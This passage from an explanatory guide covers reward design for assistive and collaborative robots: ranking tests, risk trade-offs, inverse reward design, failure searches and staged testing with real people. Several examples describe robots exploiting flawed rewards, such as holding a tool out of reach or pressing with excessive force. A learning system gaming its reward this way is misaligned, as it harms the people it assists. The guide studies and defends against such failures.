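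Someone who asks for more help after a month may have learned to use it well, or may be making less effort of their own, as the stroke patients did. The designer can't tell which from the request alone. If the device is meant to preserve the person's strength, the designer needs to measure how they walk without it before letting the device give more help. If it is meant to get a tired person to the shops, asking for more help may be sensible.

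People can also get used to a robot that suits them badly and stop asking for anything else. Occasionally offering a different setting, with an easy way back to the old one, gives them a chance to notice the poor fit.

### Simulated partners with private habits

A robot trained in simulation can adapt to a simulated person who behaves differently from the people it will assist. In some assistive simulators, including *Assistive Gym*, the robot and the simulated person can learn together and share one reward, so they may settle on a habit that works only with each other. For example, the simulated person may learn to turn their head left whenever the spoon passes their shoulder, while the robot learns to deliver the food there. If a real person kept still, the spoon would hit their cheek.

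Training in simulation does not reveal this problem, because the pair keeps succeeding. If turning left and turning right work equally well, a robot could feed the partner it trained with every time but succeed only half the time with partners from other training runs. This is one reason to be cautious about the large gains in *Assistive Gym* when the simulated person could move and cooperate.

*Assistax* tests robots with partners they haven't trained with. For each task, the researchers trained 630 simulated people with different preferences and disabilities, each alongside a robot. They then discarded those robots, split the simulated people into two groups, trained a new robot with one group, and tested it with the other. Robots coordinated less well with unfamiliar partners who had new combinations of preferences, but the gap shrank considerably when the two groups were similar.

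*Assistax* lets both the robot and the simulated person observe the preferences, so the gap doesn't seem to come from the robot not knowing what its partner wants. The robot also has to handle the way the partner moves, and it may not have learned how to act on a new combination of preferences. But the simulated people in this test no longer learn. A real person might adjust to the robot and close some of the gap, or might move in ways that none of the 630 did.

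Giving the robot and the person separate rewards is more realistic, but it doesn't remove the habits they share. Qin and colleagues criticise joint training on one reward because a robot can't know everything a person wants. Their robot predicts how the simulated person will move and estimates that person's preferences. In simulated feeding, the penalty for spilled food was 2.67 for a robot that did neither, 2.90 with predictions alone, and 0.65 with both. In bed bathing, the full method raised success from 15% to 60%.

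However, the robot and the simulated person still trained at the same time, and the researchers didn't test the robot with unfamiliar partners, so some of the improvement could come from the two getting used to each other. Training with many partners makes habits that suit only one of them less useful, because a robot that relies on one person turning left does badly with everyone who doesn't. The partners should include some who move late, do nothing or change their minds halfway, since a person in a care home may do any of these while the robot is bringing the spoon.

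## Testing, revising and monitoring a reward

A robot trained with many simulated partners may still meet someone who moves in a way none of them did. A reviewer can find many faults in its reward before that happens. The tests below are in order of roughly least to most effort, and the first three don't require training a robot.

| Test | What the reviewer does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ranking | Asks intended users to rank a dozen or more varied behaviours, some of them bad, and compares the reward's ranking | No behaviour the users call unacceptable scores above one they accept |
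| 2. Exchange rates | Converts the weights into trades, including trades against the risk of injury | The person who would bear the loss accepts every trade |
| 3. Inaction | Scores a robot that does nothing and one that stops halfway | Both score below every acceptable handover and above every harmful one |
| 4. Hard optimisation | Trains several robots for longer than planned and watches the highest-scoring runs | The users would accept all of these runs |
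| 5. Omitted measures | Checks quantities that the reward doesn't use, such as peak force | Each stays within a bound that the reviewer fixed before training |

### Does the reward rank behaviour as people do?

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a way to put a number on the first test. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* takes the pairs of behaviours that a person has ranked and checks whether the reward puts each pair in the same order:

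$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $Q$ the number in opposite orders, $X$ the number tied only under the reward, and $Y$ the number tied only for the person. A value of 1 means full agreement and −1 means every pair is reversed.

If a worker ranks the three real handovers C, A, B, as the equal-weight sum does, all three pairs match and the coefficient is 1. Adding D, the robot that holds the tool just out of reach, lowers the coefficient to 0 even though the reward is the same. The worker ranks D last but it scores highest under the reward, so three of the six pairs are reversed.

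Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of behaviour, such as those of robots partly trained on different rewards. In a simple game on a 4 × 4 grid, coefficients from 12 behaviours closely tracked those from 1,200. Twelve may be too few for a handover, which can go wrong in many more ways than a move on a grid.

A reward with a high coefficient can still have a dangerous fault. In one of their examples, a reward gives a self-driving car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, although most people would rank it below. The reward's ranking matches people's on the other five pairs of behaviours, and the coefficient is 0.67. With 12 behaviours there are 66 pairs, and a single reversal like this would leave the coefficient at 0.97. The pass condition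 in the table therefore concerns unacceptable behaviours and sets no minimum for the coefficient.

The coefficient seems to help designers. In the 2025 study, 11 people with reinforcement learning experience chose between ready-made rewards for the grid game. They picked the one that trained better policies 93% of the time when they could see the coefficient, and 65% of the time when they could see only the rewards. However, the "expert" ranking came from the game's own scoring rule, which is more consistent than a real person's judgment.

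Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave eleven practitioners the harder task of tuning eight reward weights for a spacecraft-landing game, guided by one researcher's choices between pairs of video clips. Programs trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who didn't (p = 0.042, one-sided). The standard error in the second group was also 20 percentage points, which fits one reward that nearly always worked and four that almost never did. With groups this small, one more lucky participant would have changed the result. People who saw the coefficient reported less mental workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

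### Trades against the risk of injury

A reviewer can read ordinary exchange rates from the weights and ranges, such as how much posture the robot will give up to save a second. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, do the same for risk. They compare a safe default with a gamble, and find the probability of success $p$ at which the reward is indifferent between the two:

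$$G(\text{default})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{failure})$$

where $G$ is the total reward for each outcome. Suppose leaving the tool on the bench scores 0, a gentle handover scores 0.63, and a handover that bruises the worker's hand scores −5. A penalty of 5 looks severe beside totals that never exceed 1. But $p$ comes out at 0.89, so the robot would rather hand over the tool than leave it on the bench even if it bruised the worker nearly one time in nine. Over 400 handovers, that is about 45 bruises in a shift. To make the robot refuse at a risk above one in 100,000, the penalty would have to be about 63,000.

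This reward fails the second test but passes the third, since leaving the tool on the bench scores below a good handover and above a bruise. Many published rewards fail even the third. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and examined ten in detail. They could calculate scores in nine of those ten for a car that stays parked and one that drives halfway and then crashes. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher than staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was for a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody.

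A lenient penalty can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a robot that loses 63,000 points for every bruise while it is still a beginner may learn never to move, as the arm-lifting robots nearly did with much smaller penalties. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can write down the true penalty, start training with a smaller one and raise it as the robot improves. For a robot that touches people, it seems safer still to set a hard limit so that the robot can't trade injury against other rewards, and to use this calculation to check what behaviour the reward would encourage if the limit failed.

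The third test needs one exception. If the robot stops because the person asked it to, the reward should not count that as an unfinished handover.

### Rewards tuned until the robot behaves

Eight of the research groups that Knox and colleagues contacted explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. A reward tuned this way suits the learning algorithm, training time and roads used during the tuning, but nobody knows what it does under other conditions.

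In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards and found evidence of this overfitting. They also found that experts typically judge how good each step is, while the algorithm maximises the total. Judging step by step can mislead, as with the speed penalty in *Assistive Gym*, which looks right at each step but does almost nothing to slow a whole movement.

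For the fourth test, the reviewer should therefore change what the designer kept fixed, by using another algorithm, a longer training run, and simulated people who weren't used in tuning. The designer shouldn't see these conditions beforehand, because adjusting the reward after each failed test tunes it to the test.

Language models can now design rewards by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes several rewards, a program trains a robot on each, and the model revises the best one. On the itch-scratching task from *Assistax*, a robot trained on one of these rewards earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own task reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about twenty times the contact limit for a clamped upper arm. Some of that force may come from the way the simulator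 handles contact. But the robot also scored badly on *Assistax*'s separate reward for human preferences, so the fifth test would have caught the problem.

Watching videos might not have revealed a force of 3,000 newtons. Two of the researchers rated clips of the trained robots for whether they had completed the task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark scores on simple table-top tasks (0.78) but only weakly on *Assistax* (0.36). This doesn't establish whether the raters or the benchmark were wrong, and two raters is very few. But viewers can't see how much force a robot applies, so they need the force log as well as the video.

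### Treating the written reward as evidence

No list of tests will cover every bench the robot ever works at. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot should allow for this. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and gives that evidence weight only for situations like those the designer had in mind. In the version that He and Dragan (2021) use in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, the probability that a designer who really wants $w^*$ writes down the reward $\tilde w$ is

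$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto e^{\beta\,R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde w})}$$

where $\xi_{\tilde w}$ is the behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's test situations, $R_{w^*}$ is how good that behaviour really is, and $\beta$ is how reliable the designer is. A designer is likely to write a reward that works in the situations they tested.

Suppose the designer tested the tool handover only on a clear bench. The robot now works at a bench with a tray of parts in the way, and the reward has no term for trays. Passing straight over the tray scores 0.70 under the written reward, and going around it scores 0.60. At first, the robot treats it as equally likely that passing over a tray carries no penalty or a 1-point penalty.

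1. On a clear bench, both possibilities lead to the same behaviour and the same score. The written reward is no evidence either way, so each keeps a probability of 50%.
2. Passing over the tray is then really worth either 0.70 or −0.30, an average of 0.20. Going around is worth 0.60 in both cases.
3. The robot goes around.

The result would be different if the tray had been on the bench during testing. If the designer could have written a reward that produced either path, and $\beta$ is 5, a designer who doesn't care about trays has about a 62% chance of writing a reward that sends the robot straight over, compared with about 1% for a designer who does care. The probability that the designer doesn't care about trays is now about 98%, so the straight path is worth 0.68 on average, and the robot takes it.

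The method can leave a robot with no acceptable path across a cluttered bench, because the robot treats every unfamiliar object as a possible hazard. It then needs a fallback, such as asking the worker. The robot also can't be cautious about objects it doesn't detect. If the camera doesn't pick out the tray, the new bench looks the same to the robot as the old one.

### Searching for failures

He and Dragan use the same uncertainty to help the designer before the robot goes into use. Their program keeps a set of possible true rewards that fit what the designer has written so far. It searches a large collection of simulated situations for the one where the designer's next revision should narrow that set the most. The designer looks at how the robot would behave there and revises the reward, and then the search starts again.

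In the handover example, testing a bench with a tray would show whether trays matter, whereas testing another clear bench would add no information. He and Dragan tested the method on a simplified driving task in which a car merges into another lane among other cars and obstacles. With both simulated designers and robotics experts, the method found harder test cases and improved the reward sooner. However, the program can only propose situations that its simulator can build, so if the simulator has no trays, the program will never prompt the designer to consider them.

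Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, search for revealing behaviours instead of revealing situations. Their program constructs imaginary behaviours and asks the user to label each step good, neutral or unsafe. It looks for behaviours of four kinds:

- those where several learned rewards disagree most
- those that the learned reward scores highest
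- those that it scores lowest
- those least like anything the user has already labelled

The highest-scoring behaviors matter most for reward hacking. A search like this might well have shown a designer the spoon behind the head before any robot had trained on the reward. In a simulated navigation task, the finished robot never entered an unsafe area, while robots trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. The users in these experiments were also simulated, so they did not tire of answering as a person might.

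Without some restraint, the search comes up with behaviours that make no sense to anyone, so Reddy and colleagues add a term that favours realistic ones:

$$\max_\tau\; J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how revealing the behaviour $\tau$ is, $p$ is how likely it is under a model of what normally happens, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts.

A designer can apply the same formula to the person's movements. Huck and colleagues trained a simulated worker to walk into danger, and a reviewer could likewise train a simulated diner to make a feeding robot fail. If $\lambda$ is zero, the diner will move their head faster than a real person could, which reveals nothing useful. With a larger $\lambda$, the search might find that the spoon hits the cheek whenever the diner turns to answer a neighbour. It's best to repeat the search with several values and record how unusual a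 movement has to be before the robot fails, because a robot that fails only when someone lunges sideways is much safer than one that fails when someone coughs.

The model of normal movement has to be based on the intended users. A model based on healthy adults would give tremors a low probability, so the search would skip movements that a care robot encounters every day.

### When real people replace simulated ones

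*Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) showed early on how much testing with a simulated person can miss. Eight able-bodied people, aged 19 to 24, interacted in virtual reality with robots trained entirely in *Assistive Gym*. Participants wore a headset, held a controller in each hand, and sat in a real wheelchair or lay in a real hospital bed. The robots were the PR2, which stands beside the person, and the Jaco, an arm fixed to the wheelchair or a table.

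| Task | Robot | Success with simulated people | With real people in VR | With real people, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | PR2 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| | Jaco | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | PR2 | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| | Jaco | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching | PR2 | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| | Jaco | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bed bathing | PR2 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| | Jaco | 28% | 0% | 0% |

In bed bathing, the PR2 moved away from the person. In pilot tests, the researchers had already traced such failures to the simulated people, who came in only two heights and never bent at the waist. They retrained the robots with varied torso heights and waist angles to produce the revised policies in the last column. The old and new policies had similar rewards and success rates in simulation, so only the tests with real people revealed a difference between them.

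The paper describes the revised policies as dramatically better, and participants did rate them significantly higher for success, comfort and safety. For bed bathing, though, only the reward improved, rising from −87 to −18 for the PR2 and from −126 to −16 for the Jaco. Neither robot reached the pass mark of wiping 30% of the markers on the arm for anyone, which a reviewer who looked only at the reward would have missed. Participants couldn't feel the washcloth, so they rated comfort and safety by how the motion looked.

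Two benchmarks from 2026 test newer robots around active people. These robots learned by copying recorded demonstrations, not from a reward, so their failures aren't reward faults, but the results are still useful for choosing what to measure. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses animated people who indicate what the robot should do, complete part of the task, interrupt it or work nearby. A hand-written controller that knew every object's location succeeded in 99% of trials when it also knew what the person was doing, and in 48% when it didn't. On the tasks with interruptions, its success rate without that information was close to zero.

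Zhou and colleagues counted any trial with a collision as a failure. The most successful learned policy completed 19% of its trials and hit the person in 21%. Another completed only 10% but hit the person half as often. Ranking these two policies by success rate would therefore favor the more dangerous one, so a reviewer needs to look at collisions separately, even if the success measure includes them.

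The researchers also tested one task on a real arm, with 30 trials in each setting. A policy trained without people succeeded in 40% of trials when it worked alone, 13% when a person did part of the job, and none when a person interrupted. Training with the animated people raised success to 33% when a person did part of the job, but the policy still failed every trial when a person interrupted. The researchers warn that safety in simulation is not evidence of safe deployment. Their real-world setup also couldn't measure the distance between the arm and the person precisely.

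Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HRIBench*, found a similar weakness in simulation. The best success rates were 53% when a person instructed the robot, 50% when the two worked together and 10% when the person got in the way. On the last group of tasks, every policy had a perfect score for doing the steps in the right order, so a reward for correct order would have given them all full marks even though the best success rate was only 10%.

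### From simulation to the intended users

Each of these studies found faults that an earlier kind of test had missed, which is a good reason to introduce people into testing gradually. The order below is a practical suggestion, since no trial has compared different ways of doing this.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Exploits, bad trades, habits that suit one partner | All five tests pass with simulated people the robot hasn't trained with |
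| Dummy with force sensors | Real forces, snagged cloth, stops that come too late | Forces stay within the limits when someone moves the dummy at awkward moments, and every stop works |
| Healthy volunteers | Fright, discomfort, ways of adapting to the robot | The volunteers' rankings match the reward's, and none of them had to put up with something to finish |
| Intended users | Tremor, fatigue, fragile skin, a stop control they can't reach | The person, and the clinician where there is one, agree to reduce supervision |

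Virtual reality fits between the first two stages because it shows how people react before the robot can touch them. A dummy registers every force but doesn't react. Healthy volunteers can pretend to have a weak arm, but they will instinctively avoid a spoon that comes in too fast, which an intended user may be unable to do.

The number of trials limits what each stage can establish. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Thirty trials without a failure therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 10%, and the 360 gentle handovers in the *ContactRL* test can't rule out a hard contact in 0.8% of handovers, or about three in a shift of 400. For this reason, supervision should continue well into the last stage.

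### What to log and when to revise

Reward design assumes a stable setting, as *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out, but a person's life is rarely stable. A resident's swallowing gets worse, a new caregiver moves the table, or the factory changes the tool. To make such changes visible, the log should record each reward term separately for every handover or bite, along with the raw force and distance and any stop, push or override by the safety filter. It should also record the version of the reward, with its weights and ranges, because a total from March can't be compared directly with one from May if someone changed the time range in April. In a person's home, cameras and microphones record far more than this, so the designer should agree with the person on what to keep and who may see it.

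Some signs call for taking the robot out of use at once, such as an injury, a force above the hard limit or a stop that didn't work. Others call for a review of the reward:

- The total rises while stops, pushes or complaints also rise.
- One term hardly varies any more.
- The person ranks a few recorded handovers differently from the way they did a month ago.
- The sensors report postures, speeds or objects outside the range of the tests.
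- The person uses the robot less, or only when somebody asks them to.

None of these proves that the reward is at fault, since a worn gripper can cause complaints too. The designer can check by comparing the reward's scores for what the robot did and what it should have done. Knox and colleagues suggest constructing an example of the correct behaviour by editing the log of the bad behaviour as little as possible to remove the bad part.

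They also distinguish good reasons for changing a reward from bad ones. If a designer learns from the log that the worker hates having the tool arrive from behind, that is new information about the goal and should be added to the reward. Lowering the penalty on force because the robot keeps failing to learn, however, changes the goal to suit the robot. If the robot needs easier scoring at first, the designer can add temporary hints and keep them separate from the reward the reviewer tests.

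After any change, the robot returns to simulation and repeats all five tests. The recording that prompted the change should be added to the behaviours in the first test, so that every later version of the reward has to give it the same rank as the worker did.
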